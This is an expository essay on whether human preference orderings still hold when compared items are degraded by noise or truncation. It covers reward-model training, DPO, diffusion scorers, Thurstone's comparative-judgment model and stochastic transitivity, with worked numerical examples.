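# When human preference orderings survive degradation of the items compared

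## What does it mean for a preference to survive degradation, and who relies on it?

Preference data record which of two items a person liked better. Developers of image generators and chatbots collect hundreds of thousands of these records, almost always for finished items, such as two complete images for one text prompt or two complete answers to one question. Many training methods then apply the records to items that nobody compared, such as the same two images with random noise added or the first fifty words of the same two answers. This reuse is valid only to the extent that the preference order stays the same when information is lost. Much of the theory comes from psychologists who study judgement and economists who study choice, who worked on versions of this problem long before image generators existed.

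*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows two images generated from the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". Image A has the better layout, with a recognisable cat and dog in the right positions, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. Image B has finer detail. People generally prefer A. Heavy noise added to both images would first hide the fur and edges, along with the botched leg, and leave only a rough arrangement of shapes. Since A has the better layout, its lead should hold and may even grow. But if a viewer had picked B for its detail, the same noise would remove the reason for that choice, and someone who saw only the noisy versions could well pick A. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a case of this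 kind, in which a winner with better detail but a weaker match to the prompt can fall behind the loser once the noise is strong.

A *degradation* is any change that removes information from an item, such as added noise, blur, truncation or missing attributes. A *clean label* is a record of which of two undegraded items a person preferred. An *inherited label* is a clean label reused for the degraded versions of the same pair without asking anyone to compare them. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs whose order after degradation is the opposite of the clean order. If a certain noise level reverses the order of 120 pairs in 1,000, the flip rate is 12%. At 50%, the clean order carries no information about the degraded one.

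### Three orders for degraded items

Computing a flip rate requires a way to order the degraded items. The most literal choice is the *judged order*, obtained by showing people the noisy images or half-written answers and asking which is better. Few researchers collect these judgments. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that annotators find incomplete texts hard to compare and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons.

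The *expected-value order* ranks an unfinished item by the average quality of the finished items it leads to. For text, the unfinished item is a *prefix*, the opening part of an answer up to some token (a word or piece of a word). Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, proposes that a prefix's score should equal the expected final score of the answer, given the words so far. This average is taken over possible continuations, so it depends on which model writes them. A strong model may be able to produce a good answer from an opening that a weak model could not. Nikulkov concedes that such a score measures the expected outcome, not the prefix's intrinsic quality. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) applies this idea to reasoning problems, where a solution ends right or wrong, and defines the quality of a partial solution as the probability that the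 final answer is correct given the steps so far.

The *win-probability order* ranks one partial item above another if its finished version beats the other's more than half the time, regardless of the margin of each win.

Expected value and win probability can rank two prefixes differently. Suppose prefix P leads to an answer of quality 6 with probability 0.6 and quality 0 otherwise, while prefix Q always leads to an answer of quality 4. Q has the higher mean, 4 compared with 3.6, but P's answer beats Q's 60% of the time. The two rankings disagree whenever P's chance of success is between one half and two thirds, because P is more likely to win above one half but has the higher mean only above two thirds.

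The flip rate depends on which order the labels are compared with. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of finished answers, each with one answer beginning with P and one beginning with Q, and about 600 labels favour the P answer while 400 favour the Q answer. The win-probability order puts P first, so 400 labels contradict it and the flip rate is 40%. With the same answers and labels, the flip rate for the expected-value order is 60%, because it puts Q first. The judged order could agree with either, since a reader who sees only the openings may just prefer the better-written one.

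In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a stricter notion that allows no flips. They call a scorer *score consistent* if, whenever one full answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that a program that builds an answer piece by piece under such a scorer, keeping the best-scoring option each time, arrives at the answer the scorer rates highest. But the condition is restrictive for prefixes like P and Q. P's good ending beats Q's ending, so P must score at least as high as Q. Q's ending beats P's bad one, so Q must also score at least as high as P. The two must therefore tie, which leaves the search unable to choose between them by score. Most pairs of prefixes early in an answer are probably like this, because almost anything can still follow.

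Which order a developer should care about depends on the purpose. A developer who wants the best average answer should continue Q, while one whose system will face a rival in head-to-head votes should continue P. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the evaluation that pairwise data can support. For example, if P's good outcome rose from 6 to 60, its mean would rise to 36, far above Q's, but P would still win 60% of the comparisons, so a record of who won would not show the change.

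*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) finds the same effect in a related problem, where the uncertainty comes from facts about the labellers that are missing from the data. A model fitted to pairwise choices ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often an option beats the alternatives. It therefore gives very strong likes and dislikes less weight than an average of utilities would. In the paper's example, the model undervalues information about Pell Grants (US government aid for students) because only the low-income minority of students care about it, though they care a great deal.

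### How choices become scores

A preference dataset consists of triples: a prompt, the winning item and the losing item. To get from these to scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item i a score rᵢ and sets the probability that a judge picks i over j to

P(i over j) = logistic(rᵢ − rⱼ), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an item's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability.

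A *reward model* is a network that computes such a score for items outside the dataset too. For text, it is usually a language model with a small extra output layer. Training minimizes the average of −log P(winner over loser), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the standard design, the score is the network's output at the last token of the answer. The network can also produce numbers at earlier tokens, but the training loss doesn't include them.

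In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the generator to produce items that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying from the generator's starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The generator that best meets the RLHF objective has a known form: take the starting generator's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving this for r gives the score in terms of probabilities,

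r = β log(π/π₀) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt,

where π is the trained generator's probability for the answer and π₀ the starting generator's. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, the shared term cancels. What is left is a loss that needs nothing but the two generators' probabilities for the winner w and the loser l:

loss = −log logistic( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] ).

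Each direct preference optimization (DPO) update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, most strongly for pairs the current generator ranks in the wrong order.

The same formulas determine which order a reward model learns from inherited labels. Rashid and colleagues cut the winning and losing answers to the same length, keep the label, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the resulting prefixes. They prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive model, the logistic function of the gap between two prefix scores equals the probability that the first prefix belongs to the winning answer, among answers like those in the dataset. This gives the win-probability order, assuming that one score per prefix can express all the pairwise probabilities at once. Nikulkov instead adds terms to the loss that pull each prefix score towards the final score of its answer.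 The expected final score minimises those terms.

The two methods rank P and Q in opposite orders, so a developer's choice of which opening to continue would depend on the method used. If quality is also the Bradley–Terry score, judges choose with some randomness, picking a 6 over a 4 in 88% of cases and a 0 over a 4 in about 2%. P then wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02, or roughly 54%, of comparisons. Training on inherited labels therefore places P about 0.14 points above Q, while scoring by expected value places it 0.4 points below.

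Rashid and colleagues' result also changes what counts as a wrong label. If people would judge two prefixes in the opposite order to the inherited label, the label is wrong about their judgment. It is still fair evidence about win probability, just as the result of one match is evidence about how two teams compare.

### Noisy images and partial solutions

Image generators pass through unfinished items of another kind. A diffusion model learns from images that its developers have spoiled with random noise. The noisy image at noise level t is

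xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε,

where x₀ is the clean image and ε is pure noise, and the weights shift from all image to all noise as t rises. (Most current systems do this to a compressed version of the image, called a latent.) A network learns to estimate the noise in xₜ. Generation then runs in the opposite direction, from pure noise to a picture. At each step the network estimates the noise and the program removes a little of it, often adding a smaller dose of fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) puts the typical number of steps for the basic method at 1,000. So every generated image has a long series of noisy predecessors, its *trajectory*. Early steps set the global structure and later ones add fine detail, which fits what one would expect of the cat and the dog: at high noise there is little except layout to compare.

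One can also jump from a noisy image straight to a guess at the finished one, by subtracting the estimated noise ε̂ and rescaling:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜε̂) / aₜ.

This *one-step estimate* lets people use a scorer built for clean images on a noisy one. However, even a perfect network can only return the average of all the clean images that might lie behind xₜ. That average is blurry, especially at high noise, so the estimate is also a degraded item. Scoring it doesn't give the expected-value order either. For example, if a noisy image could turn into a sharp cat facing left or a sharp cat facing right, the average quality of the outcomes is high, but the average of the two pictures is a blur that would score badly.

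For text that works towards an answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, developers distinguish outcome reward models from process reward models. An *outcome reward model* learns from whether the final answer was right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual method, in which the training code copies that one label to every token of the solution, so a mistaken step is labelled correct if the final answer is right. A *process reward model* scores partial work, usually after each reasoning step, and learns from steps labelled correct, neutral or incorrect.

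Usage is looser than these definitions. Xie and colleagues, for instance, call any model that scores complete responses an outcome reward model. Some process reward models are trained on step labels made by finishing the solution several times from each step and checking how often the answer is right. Their scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, which differs from the step's soundness because a correct step may not lead to the right answer.

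When outcomes are only right or wrong, the partial solution with the higher success rate is always more likely to win. If one succeeds with probability p and another with probability q, and a tie counts as half a win, the first wins with probability ½ + (p − q)/2. The conflict between P and Q therefore cannot arise unless there are at least three grades of quality.

### Who reuses clean labels

The assumption that order survives degradation takes three forms in practice:

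- **Label copying:** the developer gives every step of a generation trajectory the label of the finished item at its end.
- **Label keeping:** the developer adds noise to two finished items, or cuts them short, and trains a scorer on the degraded pair with the clean label unchanged.
- **Scorer reuse:** the developer applies a scorer trained on finished items to unfinished ones.

The main reason to reuse preference labels for noisy versions of the same images is the cost of collecting new ones. Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of image comparisons, has over 580,000 labelled pairs in its first version. Asking people to compare each pair again at ten noise levels would take over 5.8 million more judgements, many of them about images too noisy to show much.

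Label copying came to image generation with DPO. Liang and colleagues explain that two adaptations of the method, Diffusion-DPO and D3PO, take a preference between final images and assign it to all the intermediate states. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes Diffusion-DPO's objective as covering the entire path from noise to image, and treats later methods with step-by-step feedback as relaxing the assumption of a "static preference signal". There is little difference here between copying a label to intermediate states and keeping it after an image is degraded. D3PO uses noisy images from the generator's own trajectory, whereas Diffusion-DPO makes them by adding noise to the finished picture, which is how one makes training pairs for a noise-tolerant scorer. Outcome reward models for reasoning also copy the final answer's label to every token before it.

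Liang and colleagues reject copying labels, but their own method also assumes that preferences survive noise. To train the scorer that replaces the copied labels, they add the same amount of noise to both images in a pair, "assuming that their preference order can be kept". *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the label but assumes more uncertainty as the noise rises, so the same lead in score counts for less. This guards against overconfidence in a weakened preference but doesn't correct a reversed one, because the labelled winner stays the same at every noise level. For text, Rashid and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both train on truncated answers with inherited labels, though Xie and colleagues discard the pairs on which a second reward model disagrees.

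Scorer reuse is common in reward-guided text generation, where a program uses a reward model to score an answer that is still being written. This requires an extra assumption, because the scorer was not trained to rank unfinished items. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on full answers can give a prefix any score without raising its training loss. Real networks need not behave that badly, and *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) defends scoring partial text because partial scores correlate with final ones.

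Mistakes are hardest to repair when a program discards candidates based on an early ranking. *Through the PRISM* (2026) does this for video, which takes a lot of compute to generate. Its reward model scores several partly generated videos at a high noise level, and the system finishes the top one and drops the rest. If the finished videos would have ranked in the opposite order, the system drops the better video before it is finished, and no one can compare it with the one that was kept.

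## When does noise weaken a preference, and when does it reverse it?

Noise can make an early ranking of half-finished videos go wrong in two ways. It may make the better video harder to pick out, so the system sometimes drops it. Or it may hide what makes that video better, so the system drops it most of the time. Scoring the pair again under fresh noise and averaging the results helps in the first case but makes the wrong choice more likely in the second. A model of choice from 1927 distinguishes the two cases.

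### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people are inconsistent. A judge who sees the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will not always pick the same one. Thurstone's explanation was that the perceived quality of a specimen varies from occasion to occasion around a typical value, and that the judge picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. If perceived quality follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the probability of picking item i over item j is

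P(i over j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρσᵢσⱼ) ).

Here μᵢ is the mean perceived quality of item i, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its perceived quality, which is large when the item is hard to judge. The correlation ρ runs from −1 to 1 and describes whether the two items tend to look better or worse than usual at the same time. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

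Tsukida and Gupta derive the formula in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (2011). The difference between two jointly normal quantities is also normal. Its mean is μᵢ − μⱼ, and its standard deviation is the square root in the formula. The judge picks i when this difference is positive, and Φ gives the probability of that.

Thurstone distinguished five cases. Case I applies the full formula to one judge who sees every pair many times, and Case II applies it to a group whose members judge each pair once. If every pair had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observations, so Thurstone assumed one correlation for all pairs. The method then needs at least five items, which give ten pairs to estimate nine unknowns. Case III sets the correlation to zero. Case IV also assumes that the spreads are nearly equal, which allows a simpler approximate formula, and Case V assumes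 that they are exactly equal.

In Case V, the version most people use, the square root is the same for every pair, so the choice probability depends only on the gap between the means. Case V is also close to the Bradley–Terry model behind most reward models. Tsukida and Gupta compare the two curves and find them very similar, so the results below hold for both.

Case V often fits real data badly. In *Thurstone Model*, Ostasiewicz, Dębicka and Mazurek (2024) tested it on five published data sets, and it failed on all four that had 200 or more respondents. Their cut-offs are much stricter than the usual ones, but the usual ones would also reject Case V on those four data sets, though not on the fifth, which had 22 respondents. They suggest either letting the spreads differ or using the method only to put items in order. Neither suggestion undermines the argument below, because it concerns order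 and doesn't require equal spreads.

### Why a wider spread cannot reverse a pair

The formula can be written as P = Φ(Δ/s), where Δ is the gap μᵢ − μⱼ and s is the square root. If item i is better and degradation changes the spreads but not the means, Δ stays positive. As s grows, Δ/s shrinks towards zero and P falls towards 50%, but P stays above 50% for any finite s. P drops below 50% only if Δ changes sign, which means that the mean qualities swap places.

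For example, with a gap of 1, people pick the better item 84% of the time when s is 1, 69% when s is 2 and 54% when s is 10. The order stays the same but gets much harder to detect as s grows. At 84%, five judgements are enough for the majority to favour the better item at least 95% of the time, but at 54% it takes about 420.

Ambiguity can shrink the majority that prefers the better item without reversing the preference. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) describes two specimens, B and C, that have the same mean quality and are both better than A, but C is much harder to judge. Thurstone expected perhaps 90 or 95% of judges to prefer B to A, but only 70 or 80% to prefer C to A.

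A disagreement with the clean label is therefore weak evidence of a reversal. Suppose a researcher adds noise to 1,000 pairs and collects one new judgement for each. If the clean winner still has a 54% chance of being chosen in every pair, about 460 of the new judgements will contradict the clean labels, even though no pair has changed its order and the flip rate is zero.

Choice shares also can't show why a preference has weakened. A gap of 1 with a spread of 10 gives the same 54% share as a gap of 0.1 with a spread of 1, because the formula contains only their ratio. With enough judgements, the shares do show the sign of the gap.

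The result depends on the symmetry of the normal distribution, because a lopsided spread can reverse a majority by itself. If the earlier opening P always led to an answer of its mean quality, it would lose every comparison with Q. When its results are split between 6 and 0, it has the same mean but wins 60% of comparisons. This reverses the win-probability order without changing the expected-value order. In Thurstone's model the two orders always agree, because a normally distributed difference is above zero more than half the time exactly when its mean is above zero. Thurstone considered the normal shape a safe assumption for a group of judges, unless prejudices for or against particular elements split the group. That exception may matter for preference datasets, which pool many people with different tastes.

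### Two items under the same noise

The correlation ρ affects only the spread of the difference, s, so it also can weaken or strengthen a preference but not reverse it. If both items have spread σ, then s = σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With a gap of σ/2, people pick the better item 64% of the time at ρ = 0, 69% at ρ = 0.5 and 87% at ρ = 0.9.

Thurstone described two sources of the correlation ρ. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes ρ positive. Contrast makes ρ negative, because an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse, and the difference between their perceived merits then varies more. Thurstone expected contrast to be slight for complex items such as handwriting and children's drawings, so he thought it safe to set ρ to zero for them.

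With noisy images, a developer can raise the correlation deliberately by adding the same random draw of noise to both. In the notation used earlier for noisy images, the noise then cancels when one image is subtracted from the other:

xₜ(A) − xₜ(B) = aₜ( x₀(A) − x₀(B) ).

If two images receive the same noise, a program that looked at both together could recover the whole clean difference between them at any noise level short of pure noise. A reward model scores each image separately, so sharing the noise helps it only to the extent that the noise moves both scores in the same direction. Often it won't, since a speckle that hides a face in one image may land on empty sky in the other. Even if the two scores were perfectly correlated and had equal spreads, this would only ensure that the image with the higher mean score after degradation always wins. If degradation has reversed the order of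 the means, sharing the noise makes the reversal more consistent.

### A reward model in which only confidence falls

The scorer from Liu and colleagues, called DiNa-LRM, applies Thurstone's formula to noisy images. It gives each noisy image a score r, which plays the part of the mean, and assumes a spread that grows with the noise:

P(winner over loser) = Φ( (r⁺ − r⁻) / √(2σᵤ²(t)) ), where σᵤ²(t) = kσ²(t) + σᵤ².

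σ(t) is the weight on the noise at level t. The constant σᵤ, set to 0.1, covers the ambiguity of judging clean images, and k, set to 2, controls how fast uncertainty grows. Both images at a given noise level have the same spread and the formula has no correlation term, so this is Case V with a different unit at each noise level. But in training, Liu and colleagues add the same noise draw to both images. If this makes the two scores rise and fall together, the formula overstates the uncertainty from the noise.

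Take a score gap of 0.1 and a schedule in which σ(t) = t. At t = 0 the variance σᵤ²(t) is 0.01, the denominator is 0.141, and the probability is about 0.76. At t = 0.5 the variance is 0.51 and the probability drops to 0.54. At t = 1 it is 0.52. (The last figure is only a check on the formula. At t = 1 both inputs are the same pure noise, so the actual gap between their scores is zero.)

The clean winner keeps its label at every noise level, on the assumption that noise can weaken a preference but not reverse it. The training loss for a pair is 1 − √P, where P is the probability the model gives to the clean winner. This loss is lowest when P equals 1, even for pairs that viewers would rank the other way once noise is added.

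The formula constrains confidence less than it seems to, because the network receives t as an input and can widen its score gaps as the noise rises. An appendix to the paper shows that it does. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 test pairs, added ten random draws of noise to each at five noise levels, and recorded how often the minority of the ten draws gave the opposite decision, along with the average score gap between winner and loser. The last column below applies their formula to that average gap.

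| Noise level | Draws giving the minority decision | Average score gap | Probability the formula assigns to that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.27 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.56 | 91% |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 0.93 | 87% |
| 0.6 | 2.9% | 1.25 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 6.3% | 1.41 | 81% |

For a fixed gap of 0.1, confidence falls almost to 50%. But the gaps grow fivefold from the first row to the last, and confidence at the average gap is still 81%. A flexible enough network could cancel the assumed spread completely by multiplying its scores at each noise level by σᵤ(t). The assumed spread must therefore act during training, by giving some noise levels more influence on the network than others.

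Liu and colleagues conclude from the appendix that noise causes only mild ambiguity in the decisions and that the scores are reliable. The figures show that the scorer is consistent across draws, but not whether it is right, since a scorer that picked the worse image on every draw would also have a minority share of zero. Fresh noise changes which pixels are most corrupted, but every draw at the same level removes roughly the same kind of information. If the clean label depended on that information, the scorer can pick the wrong image on all ten draws.

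On four benchmarks of human choices between finished images, DiNa-LRM agrees with people 71.5% of the time on average when it scores images at noise level 0.4. Combining three noise levels raises this to 72.5%. The two earlier diffusion-based scorers in the comparison average about 62%, and the best scorer built on a vision-language model averages 74.8%. A version of DiNa-LRM built on the same generator as one of the earlier diffusion-based scorers reaches 71.6%, so the size of the generator doesn't explain the lead over those scorers.

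The noise-dependent spread accounts for a small part of this. It adds 0.8 points over a constant spread of 0.5, which averages 70.7%. Almost all of that gain comes from one benchmark, HPDv2, where accuracy rises from 78.7% to 82.1%. Accuracy falls slightly on two of the other three. With three noise levels combined, the gain is larger, from 70.4% to 72.5%.

The scorer is most accurate on images with moderate noise, at levels between about 0.3 and 0.7, and less accurate on nearly clean ones. Noise can't add information about which image people preferred, so the peak in accuracy must come from the scorer. Its underlying network learned from noisy images, and Liu and colleagues suggest that moderate noise gives it the best balance between meaning and useful detail.

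All these benchmarks use clean labels, so they measure how well a scorer can predict the clean choice from a noisy image. They would not detect a change in the judged order. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares newer scorers, including DiNa-LRM, on 54,170 pairs at noise level 0.8. Its own method beats the other noisy-image scorers on three of four benchmarks. This is good evidence that a heavily noised image still holds some information about the clean preference, but it doesn't show whether a person would still prefer the same image when both are noisy.

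*Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026), a successor, keeps the noise-dependent term but adds an uncertainty for each image, because a shared term can't distinguish between two candidates at the same noise level. In Thurstone's terms, this replaces equal spreads with unequal ones, which is more realistic because the same noise ruins a delicate drawing but hardly affects a bold poster. Unequal spreads still can't reverse the preference between two items, although they can break some of the stronger consistency conditions on choices among three items.

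### Attributes that fade at different rates

The means themselves can cross when an item's quality has several parts and noise removes some of them sooner. Suppose quality is the sum of layout and detail. Image A has layout 1 and detail 3, for a total of 4. Image B has layout 2 and detail 1.5, for a total of 3.5. People prefer A when both are clean. Now let t be the amount of degradation, and let visible layout shrink as e^(−0.2t) and visible detail as e^(−t). A's lead is then

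1.5e^(−t) − e^(−0.2t),

since A is ahead by 1.5 on detail and behind by 1 on layout. The lead reaches zero when e^(0.8t) = 1.5, which gives t = ln(1.5)/0.8, or about 0.51. Beyond that point B is better. The last column of the table assumes that the difference in perceived quality has a spread of 1 throughout.

| Degradation t | Quality of A | Quality of B | A's lead | Share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
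| 0 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.92 | 2.19 | −0.27 | 39% |
| 2.5 | 0.85 | 1.34 | −0.48 | 31% |

By t = 2.5, B's lead is nearly as large as A's was at the start, even though both images have lost most of their quality. With more degradation, B's lead also shrinks, and the share preferring A rises back towards 50%. A researcher who checked only the clean images and the very noisy ones could see this share fall from 69% to nearly 50% and conclude that the preference had only weakened.

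With these two attributes, noise can reverse a preference only when the preferred image won on detail despite a worse layout, as the example of the cat and the dog suggested. The flip rate therefore depends on how many such pairs the dataset contains, and the formula doesn't give that number.

The exponential rates are invented, but the order in which the attributes fade has a physical basis. In an image, low spatial frequencies carry broad shapes and high ones carry fine texture. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while the noise in diffusion models has equal energy in all of them. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that noise therefore corrupts high frequencies faster and much earlier than low ones. *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026) finds the same rapid early loss of fine texture.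 Suppose a broad shape has 100 times the power of a fine texture, and the texture's power in the clean image equals that of pure noise. If the image has weight 1 − t and the noise has weight t, the texture falls below the noise in power at t = 0.5, and the shape does so only at t = 0.91. Between those levels, a viewer can make out the shape but not the texture.

Frequency is only a rough stand-in for the qualities people care about. A missing finger is a small feature but a serious fault, while a large area of plain colour may matter to no one. The calculation also assumes that viewers give hidden detail no value. If they imagine typical detail in its place, both scores rise by the same amount and the crossing doesn't move.

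### Broad and narrow peaks of quality

A second kind of crossing can occur with only one attribute. Some good items would be spoiled by a small change, while others would be nearly as good with many small changes. When noise alters an item and a generator then finishes it, the result is usually a neighbour of the original, so the order of expected values depends on how good each item's neighbours are.

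To put numbers on this, treat quality as a landscape in which each item sits on its own hill. A hill has height h and the shape of a normal curve with width w, so quality at distance d from the top is h·exp(−d²/2w²). Noise moves the item by a random normal amount with standard deviation σ. The average quality after the move is

hw / √(w² + σ²).

Take a narrow hill with height 1 and width 0.5, and a broad one with height 0.8 and width 2. With no noise the narrow hill is better, by 1 to 0.8. At σ = 0.5 its average falls to 0.71, while the broad hill's average is still 0.78. The two cross at σ of about 0.39. (This assumes that the hills are far enough apart for neither to affect the other's average.)

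Mobahi (2016) proves the general version of the formula in *Closed Form for Some Gaussian Convolutions*. If noise can push the item in n independent directions, the factor w/√(w² + σ²) is raised to the power n, and narrow hills lose their height at much lower noise levels. With ten directions instead of one, the heights of the same two hills cross at σ of about 0.11. Images can vary in many thousands of directions, although few real items are equally fragile in all of them.

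Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) observed this effect in a method for training neural networks, described in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. The method tries random variations of a network's settings and moves towards the highest average result. On one test landscape, quality increased along a path that steadily narrowed. With a large amount of random variation, the method stopped partway because too many of its variations fell off the path further along. An ordinary method that follows the slope at a single point followed the path to the end.

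Another of their landscapes was a hill with its top cut out, leaving a high ring around a hole of zero quality. With enough variation, the method settled in the middle of the hole, because the average quality over that neighbourhood was the highest available. An order based on averages can thus put the worst clean item first. Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". A population with frequent, large mutations can end up on a low, wide peak of fitness instead of a higher, narrow one nearby, as *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* illustrates.

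Fading attributes change what a viewer can see, so they affect the judged order most directly. Peak width matters because noise turns an item into something else, and it can reverse the expected-value order even when viewers would still pick the original winner from the noisy images.

### When the order is safe

In both examples the winner had more quality to lose. The order of the means survives exactly when the winner's loss of quality exceeds the loser's by less than the winner's original lead. In the layout example at t = 1, A has lost 2.08 and B 1.31. The difference of 0.77 is more than A's original lead of 0.5, so the order has reversed. If A had started with a lead of 1, it would still be ahead after the same losses, which is why labels from lopsided comparisons are safer to reuse than labels from close ones.

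Developers rarely know how much quality each item will lose, but either of two simpler conditions is enough to rule out a reversal. The first is equal loss. If both items lose the same amount of quality, the gap between them doesn't change. If they lose the same proportion, the gap shrinks but keeps its sign, as with two hills of equal width. In either case, a wider spread can weaken the preference but can't reverse it.

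The second condition is dominance, meaning that one item is at least as good as the other on every attribute. If degradation leaves a fraction cₖ of attribute k visible in both items, the better item's lead is the sum of cₖ(aₖ − bₖ), where aₖ and bₖ are the clean values of the better and worse items. No term is negative, so degradation can't reverse the preference, however unevenly the attributes fade. It can produce a tie, but only if every attribute on which the better item was ahead disappears.

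Dominance preserves the order only if each attribute fades at the same rate in both items. Suppose two images have the same layout, and A has detail 3 while B has detail 2. A's detail is fine hair that fades as e^(−2t), and B's is bold outlines that fade as e^(−t). A starts at least as good on both attributes, but B has more detail after t = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The order can reverse because "detail" combines two attributes. If hair and outlines are counted separately, A is ahead on hair but behind on outlines, so it never dominated B.

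## Can degraded items lack a consistent ranking when the clean ones have one?

Degradation can preserve the order of two items, reverse it or turn it into a tie. With three items, it can also create a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no ranking or set of scores agrees with all three results. Finished items that each have a fixed quality can't form such a cycle, and whether their degraded versions can depends on whether one uses the expected-value order, the win-probability order or the judged order.

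### Three strengths of transitivity

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. Because people's choices vary from one occasion to the next, researchers state the condition in terms of probabilities. Suppose that P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half. Three versions of the condition then differ in what they require of A and C:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** P(A over C) is also at least one half.
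- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** P(A over C) is greater than the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** P(A over C) is at least as large as the larger of the other two.

If people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, they must choose A over C at least 50% of the time under weak stochastic transitivity, more than 60% under the moderate form and at least 80% under the strong form. A ranking by majority preference needs only the weak form.

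Noise that affects some items more than others can break the strong form. Suppose A is a delicate drawing whose perceived quality, after degradation, has a mean of 1 and a spread of 3. B and C are bold posters with means of 0.5 and 0, and both have a spread of only 0.1. If the three vary independently, Thurstone's formula gives these shares:

| Pair | Gap between means | Spread of the difference | Share preferring the first |
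|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 3.00 | 57% |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.14 | over 99% |
| A and C | 1.0 | 3.00 | 63% |

Strong transitivity would require a share over 99% for A and C. If A's spread were also 0.1, as it might be before degradation, all three shares would be over 99% and strong transitivity would hold. Weak transitivity holds in both cases because each majority follows the order of the means, which can't form a cycle.

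The failure of strong transitivity matters for reward models. The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's Case V both give each item one score and base choice probabilities only on those scores. This forces strong transitivity, so no set of scores can reproduce the table. When each pair is compared equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.37 points above A and predict that A beats B only 41% of the time, when the true figure is 57%. This happens because the fitted scores follow each item's total share of wins, and B's near-certain wins over C lift it above A. A wider spread can therefore reverse the order of two items in a reward model fitted to three, even though it can't reverse the preference between the two.

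### Preference as a gap divided by a distance

Thurstone's model satisfies the moderate form as well as the weak one. The economists He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study choice probabilities of the form

P(i over j) = F( (uᵢ − uⱼ) / dᵢⱼ ).

Here uᵢ is the value of item i, and dᵢⱼ measures how different items i and j are, and so how hard they are to compare. F is an increasing function with F(x) = 1 − F(−x), such as Thurstone's Φ. The measure d must behave like a distance, which means it is the same in both directions, is zero only between an item and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from i to k is never longer than the route through j.

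He and Natenzon prove that choice probabilities for a finite set of items fit this formula if and only if they are moderately transitive. To see why the formula implies moderate transitivity, suppose i is better than j and j is better than k. The gap in value between i and k is the sum of the gaps between i and j and between j and k. By the triangle inequality, the distance between i and k is at most the sum of the other two distances. The ratio of gap to distance for i and k is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the ratios for the other two pairs, so P(i over k) is at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities. To prove the converse, He and Natenzon construct values and distances that reproduce any given set of moderately transitive probabilities. Without the triangle inequality, the formula fits exactly those probabilities that satisfy the weak form of transitivity.

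In Thurstone's model, the distance is the standard deviation of the difference between the two perceived qualities. The difference between i and k is the difference between i and j plus the difference between j and k, and the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. This holds for any spreads and correlations, so every normal model fits the formula (He and Natenzon exclude only perfectly correlated items, whose distance could be zero). Moderate transitivity therefore holds even when the noise is unequal or shared. The example of the drawing and the posters is consistent with this, since 63% is more than 57%.

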